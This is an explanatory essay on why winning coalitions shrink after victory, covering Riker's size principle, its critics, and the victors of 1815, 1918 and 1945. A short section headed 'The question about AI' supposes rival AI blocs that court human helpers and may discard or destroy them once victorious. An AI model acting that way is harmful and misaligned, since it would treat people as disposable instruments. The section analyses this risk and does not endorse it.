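# Why winning coalitions shrink after victory, and what happens to junior partners

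## Winning coalitions, junior partners and what can become of them

A winning coalition is a group strong enough to impose its will on everyone outside it. States form such coalitions to fight wars, parties to govern, and factions to seize or keep power. Many fall apart after they win, and the weaker members can then fare badly. Stronger partners may kill them, push them out of office, break their promises to them or abandon them to the enemy they fought together. Some weaker members end up richer and safer than they were before. The best-known theory of winning coalitions is in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) by the American political scientist William Riker. It includes his size principle, the claim that people build coalitions just large enough to be sure of winning.

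Riker took his tools from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Damiani (2026), in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, recounts that Riker started from the idea that a group of more than two people decides something by forming a coalition, a subgroup that can decide for the whole. The idea fits a parliament most easily, but Riker meant it for wars too. Wolford, in *The Politics of Military Coalitions*, reports that about 40 percent of the wars between states in the past two centuries have been multilateral.

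### Five players of unequal strength

In modern game theory, a simple game is one in which every possible coalition of players either wins or loses, and a winning coalition still wins if it gains members. Valentiner and Volić (2025) explain in *The topology of simple games* that one common way to determine which coalitions win is to give each player a weight and set a quota. A coalition wins when its members' weights add up to the quota or more.

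In this example, five players have strengths of 40 (A), 25 (B), 20 (C), 10 (D) and 5 (E), which could represent seats in a parliament or army divisions in the field. The strengths total 100, and a coalition needs at least 51 to win. The grand coalition of all five wins but has nobody outside it to take from. A, B and C together hold 85, which is more than they need, since either B or C could leave and the other two would still win. A minimal winning coalition is one that would stop winning if any one member left, and this game has four.

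| Minimal winning coalition | Combined strength | Left outside |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 65 | C, D, E |
| A and C | 60 | B, D, E |
| A, D and E | 55 | B, C |
| B, C and D | 55 | A, E |

A, the strongest player, can lose, because B, C and D can beat it without E. A player can also matter to a coalition far more than its strength suggests. In the coalition of A, D and E, E with its 5 is as necessary as A with its 40, since the group loses if either leaves. While the contest with B and C lasts, E can demand a lot in return for staying.

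If A, D and E win and B and C drop out of the game, the three winners hold 55 between them, so a majority is now 28. A has 40 and can decide everything alone. D and E have become what game theorists call dummies, players whose departure never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. They are as strong as before, but A needed them only against B and C, who are gone.

The example assumes that strengths can simply be added together, that the defeated side disappears and that a bare majority is enough to rule the survivors. Parliaments publish their quota, but leaders in a war have to guess it. Riker allowed for this by writing of coalitions as large as their members "believe will ensure winning", which may be larger than they need.

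### What the weak bring and what they hope to get

A junior partner is a coalition member much weaker than the leading member. It may be a small state allied to a great power, a faction inside a ruling party, a local force that fights beside a foreign army, or a group of people. D and E are junior partners to A. Their leverage is what they can withhold from A or the harm they can do to it, and in the example they lose it on the day of victory.

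*With or without you* (2025), an article on junior allies, describes secondary states as willing to give up some autonomy in return for a great power's protection, though they also try to limit their dependence on it. Partners also expect compensation for joining a coalition because, as Wolford stresses, they have to pay to mobilise, risk their soldiers and neglect other business. They may receive direct payments, a say over the spoils, a share of indemnities and reparations, or changes to the coalition's war plans and its bargaining with the enemy. The coalition's leader would rather get their help without conceding any of these. Even Britain and France, close allies fighting side by side on the Western Front in the First World War, quarrelled over effort, territory and casualties.

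Spoils are whatever victory gives the winners to divide, such as territory, offices, money or influence. Offices can matter as much as land. In 1825 the House of Representatives had to choose the American president because no candidate had won outright. Henry Clay backed John Quincy Adams, who won, and Clay then became Secretary of State. This became known as the "corrupt bargain".

Three ideas from game theory come up whenever people argue about how the winners will treat each other.

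A game is zero-sum when the players' gains and losses always cancel out. Bacharach (2018), in *Zero-Sum Games*, calls this the "polar case" from which game theory began. Riker built his theory on this case, but the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued at the time that such pure conflict is fairly rare in politics, where people mostly consent to stay in the system even when they lose a decision.

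A side payment is something a coalition's leader gives or promises a member to win or keep its support. Besides money, Riker counted promises about policy and future decisions, and even the threat of reprisal. Damiani reports that Martin Shubik, the game theorist who reviewed Riker's manuscript for the publisher, objected to including threats because he considered them part of a player's strategy rather than a payment.

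A commitment problem arises when a party cannot bind itself to a promise that it will later have the power and motive to break. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that under very broad conditions rational states have some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts in power can undermine such a settlement because neither side can trust the other to keep to it afterwards. Victory can bring such a shift within the winning coalition, as it did for D and E.

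### A scale of fates

What becomes of a junior partner after victory can be anything from annihilation to promotion. Six outcomes cover most of the range.

| Fate | What happens to the junior partner |
|---|---|
| Killed or destroyed | Former partners, or an enemy to whom those partners left it, kill its leaders or people, or it ceases to exist as a state or an organisation. |
| Removed from power but spared | It loses its offices, its army or its government, and its members live on in private life, in exile or in prison. |
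| Denied the promised share | It keeps what it had, but its stronger partners withhold territory, money or posts that they had promised. |
| Abandoned to the former enemy | Its partner withdraws or makes a separate peace and leaves it within reach of the side they fought together. |
| Kept on worse terms | The partnership lasts, but the weaker member pays more, decides less or can no longer leave. |
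| Better off than before | It ends up with more security, wealth, territory or influence than it had when it joined. |

The rows run roughly from worst to best, but abandonment is hard to place. It describes what the stronger partner did, and how bad it is for the ally depends on the enemy, who may offer an amnesty or carry out a massacre. If the enemy kills an abandoned ally, the case belongs in two rows, because the partner who left and the enemy who killed bear different kinds of responsibility.

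How well a junior partner fared also depends on the point of comparison. A state that was promised two provinces and received one is better off than before but has still been cheated. Whether it was wise to join depends on what would have happened had it stayed neutral or taken the other side. A partner that loses a province may still have struck a good bargain if its neutral neighbour ceases to exist. Historians can seldom settle that comparison with confidence, so they have to rely mostly on what the partner had at the start and what its allies promised it.

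People within the same junior partner can also meet different fates. A small party's leaders may go to prison while its voters do rather well, and a government may collect its reward while the soldiers who earned it get nothing. Fates can change over time too. A faction that looks like a clear winner in the year of victory may no longer exist five years later, so any judgment of how it fared should specify a date.

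### Break-up, war and loss

At least three things can happen after a victory: the coalition can end, its members can go to war with each other, and its weaker members can lose out. Any one of these can happen without the other two, although people often talk about the collapse of an alliance as if it were the same as the betrayal of its weaker members.

Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, define an alliance as a formal agreement among independent states to cooperate militarily. A coalition in Wolford's sense is more short-lived. It consists of states that threaten or fight a particular opponent together in a particular crisis, with or without a treaty. Leeds and Savun collected data on the endings of 304 alliances between pairs of states, all signed between 1816 and 1989. Of these, 34 percent ended because a member violated the agreement. In another 25 percent, the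 parties agreed to replace their treaty with one that carried different obligations, and 16 percent ended because the alliance had served its purpose and the members chose not to renew it.

So an alliance can lapse without harming anyone. A small state whose alliance ended after it helped fend off a threat and got what it was promised has suffered none of the bad fates in the table. In a further 11 percent of cases, an outside power conquered one or more of the members, but we can't tell from this figure whether the conquered state's ally had let it down. We also can't tell from a violation which side suffered, since a weak state can desert a strong one. The sample covers bilateral alliances generally, whether or not they ever won a war, so the 34 percent is not an estimate of how often victors cheat their allies.

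Phillips and Wolford (2021), in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, found that in 12 of the 26 coalitions that had won wars since 1815, at least two members later went to war with each other. This share is a poor measure of what happens to junior partners, because the two members who fight may both be great powers. As Wolford points out, the Korean and Vietnam wars grew out of rivalries that formed as the victorious coalition of the Second World War broke up. The central rivalry was between its two strongest members, the United States and the Soviet Union. A junior partner may even start a war against its old leader and win. A count of wars will also miss much mistreatment, because a partner too weak to resist may hand over what the strong one demands without a fight.

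Junior partners can also lose without the alliance breaking up, and this is the case people most easily overlook. Athens led a league of Greek cities in the fifth century BC, and small cities had good reason to ally with a big one for self-preservation. World Politics Review's *With Friends Like These* argues that such a league becomes an empire when the leader uses force to stop a smaller member from leaving or to extract more tribute. The alliance may last for decades, and a dataset of alliance endings would show nothing wrong, even though the weaker members are paying more and can no longer leave. They belong in the row for partners kept on worse terms.

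Wolford finds that victorious coalitions whose members have similar foreign-policy preferences tend to cooperate for longer than diverse ones. Junior partners may be safer among like-minded allies, but long cooperation is not enough to show this. It can result from shared aims, fair treatment or the inability of weak members to leave, and we cannot tell which from its length alone.

### The question about AI

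All of this bears on a possible future contest between AI systems. Suppose that AI systems form rival blocs, each acting together against the others, and that some or all of these blocs have human partners. While the blocs compete, human help might be worth having, and a bloc might treat people well to get it or to keep it from a rival. If one bloc then wins, or the blocs make peace, what would happen to the humans who had helped?

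If the systems cared about those people for their own sake, the end of the rivalry need not change much. The worry is about humans who were treated well only because they were useful. They would be junior partners in the sense used here, possibly much weaker relative to the leading members than any small state has been relative to a great power. Any outcome in the table could happen to them, including the one in the last row.

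## Riker's argument that a coalition is too large once its enemy is gone

A coalition takes its winnings from the people outside it and shares them among its members. A member the coalition could win without therefore reduces the others' shares, because there is one less person to take from and one more to share with. Riker based the size principle on this reasoning, then used it to explain why allies quarrel after a war.

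### Deriving the size principle

The derivation needs five assumptions. There are more than two players, so some can combine against others. The stakes are zero-sum. Players can make side payments, so a coalition can divide its winnings in any way its members accept. The players are rational, and they have full information about who has joined whom and what each coalition is worth. Damiani explains that by a rational politician, Riker meant one who wants to win. Riker thought that the people who matter most in politics behave this way, but not that everyone does.

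Riker took the characteristic function from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory. It assigns every coalition S a number, v(S), the total that S can secure for its members against everyone else. In a zero-sum game v(S) = −v(everyone else), so the grand coalition, which leaves nobody outside, is worth zero.

*A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions* (Butterworth, 1971) uses a game of five equally strong players, any three of whom can win. The game is shown below with equal sharing on each side.

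| Size of the winning coalition | Total winnings | Each member's share | Each outsider's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | (no outsiders) |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 15 |

If all five players start in one coalition, any four can expel the fifth and get 5 each instead of nothing. Any three of those four can then expel another and get 10 each. They have to stop there, because two players would lose. The result would be similar if the total did not change with the coalition's size, since a prize of 30 gives three members 10 each and four members only 7.5.

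Riker also considered games in which extra members raise the total winnings up to a point. If a fourth player brought the winnings from 30 to 44, each share would rise from 10 to 11, and the other three would want to keep that player. In such games the argument only rules out coalitions that have grown past the most profitable size. Riker nonetheless stated the principle without this qualification, writing that under the five assumptions "only minimum winning coalitions occur".

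Specialists were unimpressed by Riker's mathematics. Morgenstern advised Princeton University Press against publishing the book and found its outline of game theory "full of misunderstandings and gaps". Damiani is more sympathetic but still calls the proof difficult and sometimes opaque.

### Why leaders recruit more than they need

Outside the model, nobody has full information. Riker therefore stated the real-world version of his principle, which he called a sociological law, in terms of the size that members believe they need to win.

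Riker illustrated the effect of uncertainty with an imagined body of 101 people, in which 51 make a majority. Two loyal blocs have 48 members each, and five people belong to neither. Each bloc needs three of the five to win, but its leaders can't see what the other side is offering or who will accept. A leader who approaches exactly three people loses if one of them refuses. So the leader approaches four or five, and if they all accept, the coalition has 52 or 53 members. Riker expected coalitions to be larger the less their leaders know. Damiani points out that a leader could instead spend the same money on better offers to only three people, which weakens the example.

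A more serious difficulty is that a defender of the principle can explain away any oversized coalition by saying that its leaders were unsure how many members they needed. Riker therefore looked at leaders who are convinced that they have more members than they need. The principle predicts that they will try hard to shrink their coalition, so it is false if they make no effort to do so. The clearest case is a grand coalition, because its leaders can be certain that they have too many members.

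One of Riker's examples is the Democratic-Republican Party, to which nearly everyone in national politics belonged after the Federalist Party virtually disappeared following the War of 1812. When Andrew Jackson became president in 1829, Riker wrote, he led a "relatively valueless coalition to which nearly everybody claimed to belong". Jackson drove some members out and picked fights with those who resisted, though Riker did not suppose that he had a theory of coalitions. A party that contains two opposed interests can't satisfy either, so a leader who wants to get something done has to choose one and let the other leave. This is a more practical reason to shrink a coalition than giving each remaining member a larger share, and it applies even when there is no fixed prize to divide.

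### When the losers disappear

The same situation arises more abruptly in war. While the enemy is fighting, nobody knows quite how much force will be enough, so a prudent leader welcomes some surplus, though the coalition may still be close to minimal. Once the enemy surrenders and is no longer a player, the same allies become a grand coalition without having recruited anyone.

Riker argues that a coalition is worthless to its members once its enemy is gone, and Davis quotes the argument at length in *Victims of Success?*. The members keep what they have already taken from the enemy, but they can win nothing more together because nobody remains to lose it. Any further gain has to come from one of them. If there are three equally strong victors, two can combine against the third. If they can take 10 from it, each gains 5, and any two of the three have the same reason to try.

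Riker knew that the end of a war does not by itself make the next game zero-sum. He therefore also assumed that fighting a total war leaves the victors with "zero-sum habits of thought" for some time. They then reject a coalition that includes everyone and start to squabble. Riker looked for this pattern after the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, and in national independence movements that broke up once the colonial power had left.

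### Who gets pushed out

The argument predicts that the victors will drop a member, but not which one. It could be any of them if they are equally strong. Otherwise it depends on their relative strengths, and the weakest is not always the one dropped.

In the earlier example, A could rule without D and E once the three had won, which is the outcome a junior partner has most reason to fear. But B, C and D could have won instead, with strengths of 25, 20 and 10. A majority of their combined 55 is 28, which any two of them can reach together but none has alone. If partners split their winnings in proportion to strength, C gets 67 percent by joining D and only 44 percent by joining B, while D gets 33 percent with C and 29 percent with B. C and D therefore prefer each other and exclude B, the strongest of the three.

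Riker's own account of the election of 1825 follows a similar pattern. Each of the 24 states had one vote in the House, so 13 made a majority. Riker credited Jackson with 11 states at the outset, Adams with 7, and Crawford and Clay with 3 each. The other three candidates were all hostile to Jackson. After some states had shifted, Riker put Adams at 9, Jackson at 7 and the other two at 4 each, so Adams needed only one of them. Clay joined him, which gave the two exactly 13 states and excluded Jackson, who had started with the most.

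*Too Big to Prevail* reports an experiment in which coalitions divided the prize only after they had formed. A lot of voting power could then become a disadvantage, because a player who had it might dominate the division. This could help weak players who can still choose their partners, but D and E no longer had that choice.

### Paying to stay

Butterworth objected to the size principle on the grounds that a player facing expulsion has good reason to pay the others to let it stay. In the five-player game, the fourth player gets 5 inside a coalition of four and loses 15 outside a coalition of three. It could offer the other three 11 each, which would leave it with −13, since the four win only 20 in total. All four prefer this to expulsion, because the three get 11 each instead of 10 and the fourth loses 13 instead of 15, so the coalition stays larger than it needs to be. Butterworth proposed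 that the limit is instead on how many members come out ahead, while others may stay in at a loss.

In *Comment on Butterworth*, Riker (1971) replied that giving three players 33 between them amounts to saying that a coalition of three is worth 33, when the rules of the game make it worth 30. This reply is weak because the 30 is what three players can secure against the other two, and a fourth could still pay them more. Riker's own assumptions allow such side payments.

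A better defence is that Butterworth's coalition of four would not last either. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle made this case in *Minimum Winning Coalitions Reconsidered* (1974), a rejoinder to Butterworth, by examining which divisions of the winnings can survive bargaining. He noted that the excluded fifth player, who is losing 20, can invite two of the winners into a new coalition of three, offer them 12 each and keep 6. Richard McKelvey and Richard Smith gave a more general reason in an unpublished comment of 1975. If every subgroup within a coalition insists on at least what it could win alone, then in a large class of games only minimal coalitions survive. In Butterworth's coalition, the player who pays and two of those it pays have 11 + 11 − 13 = 9 between them, but they could have 30 if they dropped the third recipient.

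So the size principle can be defended only with an extra assumption about how people bargain. Shepsle (1974), in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, broadly supported it on that basis, but warned that the forces pushing coalitions towards the minimum do not keep them there. Riker (1977), in *The Minimum Winning Coalition*, also turned to this kind of bargaining theory and credited Smith with pointing out its relevance.

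Butterworth's objection is not very reassuring for a junior partner. The fourth player is kept rather than removed, but on worse terms, which leave it worse off than if there had been no game. Under a theory that counts only members, this coalition would still be intact.

### How often the proof applies

Norman Frohlich, in *The Instability of Minimum Winning Coalitions* (1975), showed more generally that a surplus member can be worth keeping. Hardin, in *Hollow Victory* (1976), set the condition that the member must lose more by being expelled than the others lose by keeping it. In Butterworth's game, the other three players lose 10 by keeping the fourth, because the winnings fall from 30 to 20. The fourth player loses 15 if excluded. Any payment between 10 and 15 from the fourth player to the other three therefore suits all four.

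Hardin also showed that Riker's original proof holds for equally strong players if losing with a companion is just as bad as losing alone. Butterworth's game doesn't meet this condition, because a player loses 20 alone but only 15 with a companion. If both members of a losing pair lost 20, the three winners would have 40 between them. A fourth player would have to give up more than 20 to be worth keeping, and might as well leave. Hardin concluded that the size principle is valid only for a very restricted class of games.

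However, that class includes a case that matters after wars, in which there are three or four equal victors and a majority is needed to win. The losing side then never has more than one member, since two against two is a deadlock. The loser has no partner to help reduce its loss, so the game always passes Hardin's test. To join the other two, a third victor would have to give them at least as much as they could take from it anyway. Riker's argument is therefore stronger for a few equal great powers than for a large parliament, though a coalition that includes junior partners is by definition not one of equals.

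The evidence from voting bodies was mixed. Michael Leiserson found that the size principle fitted coalitions among the factions of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party. Hardin found that recorded votes in the US House of Representatives overwhelmingly violated it, with more than 20 percent nearly unanimous. Those votes are evidence against the principle as a general law of politics, but they are less informative about victors in a war, because a bill may have no losers who would bother to oppose it.

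David Rohde's study of the US Supreme Court bears more directly on what happens to a coalition without an enemy. A majority opinion needs the agreement of only five of the nine justices. Unanimous and very large groups formed more often than chance would produce in cases that Rohde classed as threats to the Court, while bare majorities did so in the other cases. We would expect this pattern if an outside danger holds a large coalition together. Hardin was unconvinced because the raw data did not support Riker's principle and Rohde had himself decided which cases were threatening. Groups of eight and nine were also oddly common in the cases without a threat.

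### When peace is worth something

All of these disputes rest on the zero-sum assumption, which is the easiest part of Riker's argument to doubt. Allies who have won a war can all gain by trading, disarming and rebuilding. Richard Fagen, a largely favourable reviewer, thought the assumption suited legislatures better than international politics. Riker defended it by arguing that a contest that is not zero-sum can still work like one if its participants experience it as pure conflict.

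Riker's argument depends heavily on this, as a small change to the game of three victors shows. Suppose that peace is worth 12 to them in total, or 4 each, so that the grand coalition is worth 12 instead of nothing. If two attack the third, all three lose the value of peace, and the attackers need to seize more than 8 between them to come out ahead. If they can take only 6, they do better to leave the third alone, and Riker's reason for breaking up the grand coalition no longer holds.

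This does not guarantee the third victor its 4. The other two can threaten an attack that would leave it with −6, and it may accept almost any smaller loss to avoid that. The threat is not entirely convincing, because the attackers would also lose their gains from peace. But when peace is valuable, the stronger partners have a reason to keep a weak one in the coalition, though not much reason to give it a fair share.

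Fear can make states treat cooperation as zero-sum again, even when everyone stands to gain. Davis compares Riker's argument with that of Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of the balance of power, who argued that insecure states ask who will gain more from cooperation. If a partner might use the larger share to attack later, a state may refuse a bargain that would make both richer. Davis doubts that such worries explain most quarrels between victors. The timing of past quarrels could help distinguish these worries from the habits of thought Riker describes. Habits formed in war should fade, so they should cause quarrels soon after victory, whereas fear of a partner's growing strength could break up a coalition many years later.

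## What happened to war-winning coalitions after 1815

Riker concluded from the aftermath of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars that "the winning coalitions of total war do not long survive victory". Davis quotes this line as an example of the conventional wisdom. The victors quarrelled each time, but in 1815 they reconciled within three months, and after 1918 Britain and France argued for years without becoming enemies. The winning side split into two hostile camps only once, after 1945.

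### Poland and Saxony in 1815

In March 1814, Russia, Prussia, Austria and Britain promised each other at Chaumont to stay allied for twenty years. They defeated Napoleon that spring, and by the autumn they were quarrelling over Poland and Saxony. Tsar Alexander I, whose troops occupied most of Poland, wanted to turn it into a kingdom with himself as king. Some of that land had belonged to Prussia, which now wanted all of Saxony instead, because the Saxon king had stayed with Napoleon too long. Russia and Prussia supported each other's claims. Britain and Austria did not want Russian power to reach so far into central Europe, and Austria did not want a much larger Prussia on its northern border.

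At the end of December the Prussian chancellor, Hardenberg, suggested that further refusal might mean war. On 3 January 1815 Britain and Austria signed a secret defensive alliance with France, whose capital Austrian troops had entered as conquerors nine months earlier. Each of the three promised 150,000 men if one of them came under attack.

The victors' split is close to what Riker's theory predicts, except that the theory assumes the loser no longer takes part. The four victors were deadlocked two against two, and the obvious way to break the deadlock was to bring France back in. Their division helped France regain its place among the great powers sooner than it otherwise might have.

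Russia and Prussia then gave way. Under a compromise in February, Prussia took about two-fifths of Saxony's population and some land on the Rhine, while Alexander kept most of the Polish territory he wanted. Napoleon escaped from Elba at the end of that month and reached Paris on 20 March. The four allies renewed their pact five days later. Napoleon found the French copy of the secret treaty and sent it to Alexander, hoping to split the allies, but the Tsar stayed in the coalition. In November 1815, after Waterloo, the four signed the Quadruple Alliance, and in 1818 they in effect enlarged it to include France.

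The allies compromised over Saxony before Napoleon returned, so his return did not save the coalition. It probably mattered more for what followed, because it gave the victors a reason to make their alliance last. Davis notes that the Tsar even used the fear of France, opposing its partition partly because a France that was still dangerous would discourage Austria and Prussia from acting independently in central Europe.

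The smaller allies had less say than the great powers. After Waterloo, the Netherlands and some of the small German states joined Prussia in demanding large annexations from France, and the other great powers overruled them. But the great powers wanted stronger neighbours around France, so they gave Belgium to the Netherlands and Genoa to the Kingdom of Sardinia. Britain and Russia, two of the great powers in the coalition, did not fight each other until 1854.

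### Britain and France after 1918

The coalition that won the First World War changed before its victory. Russia left after the Bolshevik revolution and made a separate peace with Germany in March 1918. The United States had joined in April 1917, but called itself an "associated" power rather than an ally.

After the armistice, France wanted to annex the Saar and detach the Rhineland from Germany. US President Woodrow Wilson and British Prime Minister David Lloyd George refused, and offered instead to defend France against any future German attack. France, though itself a great power, dropped its demand for a separate Rhineland and received neither guarantee. The US Senate failed to approve the American one, and the British one lapsed because Lloyd George had made it conditional on American approval.

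Davis concentrates on the dispute over reparations. The victors set Germany's bill at 132 billion gold marks and demanded 2 billion a year plus 26 percent of the value of its exports. France needed the money to rebuild and was glad that the debt held Germany back, but only a healthy German economy could earn enough to pay it. Britain cared more about economic recovery on the continent. When Germany struggled to pay in late 1921, Britain let it pause payments and urged the French to be more lenient. In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, to force it to pay.

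Davis argues that if Britain had feared French power or envied French gains, this was the time to resist, yet it did very little. In 1924 the two governments accepted the Dawes Plan, an American-backed scheme for restarting German reparations payments. The next year Britain, France, Germany and others signed the Locarno Pact, in which Germany guaranteed its border with France. Davis concludes that Britain and France both saw Germany as the main danger and disagreed only over how to deal with it.

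This is convincing for Germany, but Britain and France behaved worse toward each other in the Near East, where they were dividing up the Ottoman Empire. In October 1921, France made its own agreement with the Turkish nationalists, while Britain was still sympathetic to the Greeks who were fighting them. In September 1922, French troops withdrew from Chanak on the Dardanelles and left the British to face the Turkish army alone. This was a serious quarrel over the spoils of a common victory, but it never came close to war between the two allies.

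### How the alliance of 1945 came apart

The Soviet, American and British leaders were discussing the postwar map long before they had won. The National Interest's *How Do Alliances End?* argues that allies turn to their own interests once they are out of mortal danger, and gives the example of Stalin and Churchill competing for advantage when victory began to look likely. But Stalin raised the division of Europe with the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, as early as December 1941, when the German army was still close to Moscow.

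Poland was the most awkward subject. Britain had gone to war in 1939 after Germany invaded Poland, and the Polish government-in-exile in London had troops fighting alongside the British. But the Soviet Union had also invaded Poland that year, under its pact with Hitler, and Stalin wanted to keep the eastern half of the country.

In April 1943 the Germans announced that they had found the graves of Polish officers at Katyn, where the Soviet secret police had shot thousands of them in 1940. The Polish government asked the Red Cross to investigate, and Stalin broke off relations with it. At Tehran later that year, Churchill and Roosevelt accepted in private, without consulting the Poles, that the Soviet Union would keep most of eastern Poland and that Poland would get German land instead.

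In the summer of 1944 the Red Army entered Poland, and Stalin set up a rival Polish authority under communist control. The resistance loyal to the Polish government in London rose against the Germans in Warsaw on 1 August. Soviet forces nearby gave it little help, and for weeks Stalin would not let Allied supply planes land on Soviet airfields. The Germans crushed the uprising after two months.

By the time the three leaders met at Yalta in February 1945, the Red Army controlled almost all of Poland, and Roosevelt wanted Soviet help against Japan. Stalin agreed that the communist-led government would include other Poles and hold free elections. The next month, Soviet officials invited sixteen leaders of the Polish underground to talks and arrested them. In July, Britain and the United States recognised the enlarged government and withdrew recognition from the Polish government-in-exile in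 London. The communists rigged the election of January 1947, and the main opposition leader, Stanisław Mikołajczyk, fled that autumn.

Poland survived as a state, but it lost about 180,000 square kilometres in the east and gained only about 100,000 from Germany. Its wartime government lost power for good, and many who had fought for it went to prison. Its western allies left it to another member of the winning coalition, so Poland is not quite a case of a partner abandoned to the former enemy.

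The timing also fits Riker's account poorly, because the decisions that did Poland the most damage came during the war rather than after the enemy's defeat. Churchill and Roosevelt gave way to Stalin over Poland because they still needed him, so their effort to keep the coalition together harmed a junior partner.

The alliance of the three great powers lasted only a little longer. At Potsdam in the summer of 1945 they agreed that each would take reparations mainly from its own zone of Germany, which made it easier to run the zones as separate countries. That autumn the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, was still willing to let Moscow set the limits of its neighbours' foreign and defence policies, as long as those countries held free elections, allowed open trade and admitted western journalists.

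Stalin wanted more control than that. In 1946, Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran past the agreed withdrawal date, and the Truman administration concluded that the Soviet Union was breaking its postwar obligations. In 1947, the United States began sending aid to Greece and Turkey and offered Europe the Marshall Plan, which Stalin made Poland and Czechoslovakia refuse. Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in June 1948. By the end of 1949, Germany had split into two states and the United States and its western allies had formed NATO, a military alliance directed against the Soviet Union.

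### Davis's two tests

Davis examined these three coalitions and two others, all of which included great powers and won wars between 1814 and 1945. He asked whether the allies fell out after victory and, if so, why. To find the causes, he followed disputes step by step, a method called process tracing.

Davis tested balance-of-power theory, which predicts that victors will fear each other's gains and see each other as the main remaining threat. Davis therefore looked for allies that began to balance against each other, for instance by forming alliances against a former partner, or that failed to divide the spoils because they worried about their relative gains.

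Britain, France and the Ottoman Empire fought Russia in the Crimean War, and the Kingdom of Sardinia sent 15,000 men. Austria joined the alliance in December 1854 but gave only diplomatic support. After making peace in 1856, Britain, France and Austria signed a treaty to guarantee the settlement. The British prime minister, Lord Palmerston, worried about French ambitions but thought an alliance was the best way to restrain France. Davis finds strains in this coalition but no falling-out.

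In 1864 Prussia and Austria took the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein from Denmark. The next year they agreed that Prussia would run Schleswig and Austria would run Holstein. In 1866 they went to war, and Prussia won and annexed both duchies. Davis argues that the duchies were a pretext for a deeper conflict over whether Germany would unite under Prussia and without Austria. Since the two had managed to divide the spoils, he does not consider the war a quarrel over them.

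The table sets Davis's findings beside a later war between two important members of each coalition. The wars are not part of his tests.

| Victory | Davis's finding | Later war between members | Years after victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over Napoleon, 1815 | No falling-out, and a stronger alliance | Britain against Russia, 1854 | 39 |
| Over Russia, 1856 | Strains but no falling-out | France against Austria, 1859 | 3 |
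| Over Denmark, 1864 | War over German unity, not spoils | Prussia against Austria, 1866 | 2 |
| Over Germany, 1918 | Disagreement about means | Italy against Britain and France, 1940 | 22 |
| Over Germany and Japan, 1945 | Falling-out that partly fits the theory | United States against China, 1950 | 5 |

Davis concludes that victorious coalitions rarely fall out and that only the 1945 coalition fits the balance-of-power account, and only partly. The victors of 1945 did divide the spoils, including Germany. Churchill also sided with the United States, the stronger of his two partners, whereas Waltz's version of the theory says that states should join the weaker side. Davis thinks the alliance broke up mainly because Stalin would not allow free elections in eastern Europe. He suggests that there might have been no Cold War if the Soviet Union had been an established democracy. More generally,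 he thinks that victors fall out when they disagree about the principles the peace should rest on.

Much of Davis's account is open to dispute. He does not discuss the secret treaty of January 1815, which seems to meet both of his criteria. Britain and Austria allied against two former partners because they could not agree how to divide the spoils. The alliance did not last, but a fair reading is that the coalition fell out and then recovered.

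The Austro-Prussian case is also weak evidence against the balance of power. Austria and Prussia could not both lead Germany, so they were competing for relative power whether or not they also disagreed about principles. This is arguably the case closest to Riker's zero-sum game.

Churchill's choice does count against Waltz. But Stephen Walt, another theorist Davis criticises, argued that states balance against threats, which depend on distance and intentions as well as strength. The Soviet army was in the middle of Europe and the United States was across an ocean, so Walt's theory can explain why Churchill feared Stalin more. Nobody can check what a democratic Soviet Union would have done.

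The years in the last column also matter. Davis mentions the war of 1859 only in a note, and does not accept a delayed break-up as support for the theory unless the delay can be explained. This is reasonable for long delays, because great powers fought often enough that almost any two might do so eventually. The average alliance lasts only about eleven years, according to the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs' *American Alliances and the Long Peace*, so a war 22 or 39 years after victory is weak evidence about the effects of that victory. But in three of the five cases, members were fighting each other within five years. Two of those cases need a caveat, because Austria had not fought Russia and China had had a revolution in between.

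Davis also left out coalitions of smaller states, including the clearest example of a quarrel over spoils. Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro beat the Ottoman Empire in the First Balkan War of 1912–13. The great powers then created an independent Albania on land that Serbia had hoped to keep, so Serbia demanded a larger part of Macedonia than it had agreed with Bulgaria. Bulgaria attacked Serbia and Greece about a month after the peace treaty. Romania and the Ottomans then attacked Bulgaria, which lost land to all of its neighbours.

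### A model of victors and a resentful loser

Phillips and Wolford found 12 failures among 26 winning coalitions since 1815, in a count that covers large and small states. To explain why some coalitions keep the peace among themselves and others do not, they built a game-theoretic model in which power shifts between the victors while the defeated side may try to overturn the settlement. In the model, shifting power can prevent the victors from trusting each other's promises to respect the settlement, but a loser strong enough to be dangerous can make those promises credible again.

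In an example with invented numbers, two victors hold gains worth 100 before power shifts and 300 afterwards. They are equally strong at first, but after the shift the rising partner would have an 80 percent chance of winning a war between them. The winner would take all the remaining gains, and each side would lose 10 by fighting.

If the declining partner attacks before the shift, it can expect half of the 400, minus 10, or 190. If it waits, the rising partner could let it have all of the first 100. But after the shift, the rising partner can expect 230 from a war, which is 80 percent of the remaining 300, minus 10. It has no reason to accept less, so the declining partner can keep at most 70. Peace is therefore worth at most 170 to the declining partner, which does better to attack now. A promise of later generosity would not solve this commitment problem, because the rising partner would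 have no reason to keep it after the shift.

If the defeated side is strong enough to take advantage of a war between the victors, each victor's expected losses from that war rise by 30. Attacking at once is then worth only 160 to the declining partner. A later war is worth 200 to the rising partner instead of 230, so the rising partner can leave the declining one 100.

| Defeated side | Declining partner's return from attacking now | Most it can get from peace |
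|---|---|---|
| Weak | 190 | 170 |
| Strong | 160 | 200 |

A strong loser discourages the declining partner from attacking early and the rising partner from demanding too much later. The second effect disappears if the loser has collapsed by the time power shifts.

Phillips and Wolford then ran regressions on the outbreak of war between former partners and found the same pattern. War between coalition members was more likely where power shifted within the coalition, but only if the defeated side was not too powerful.

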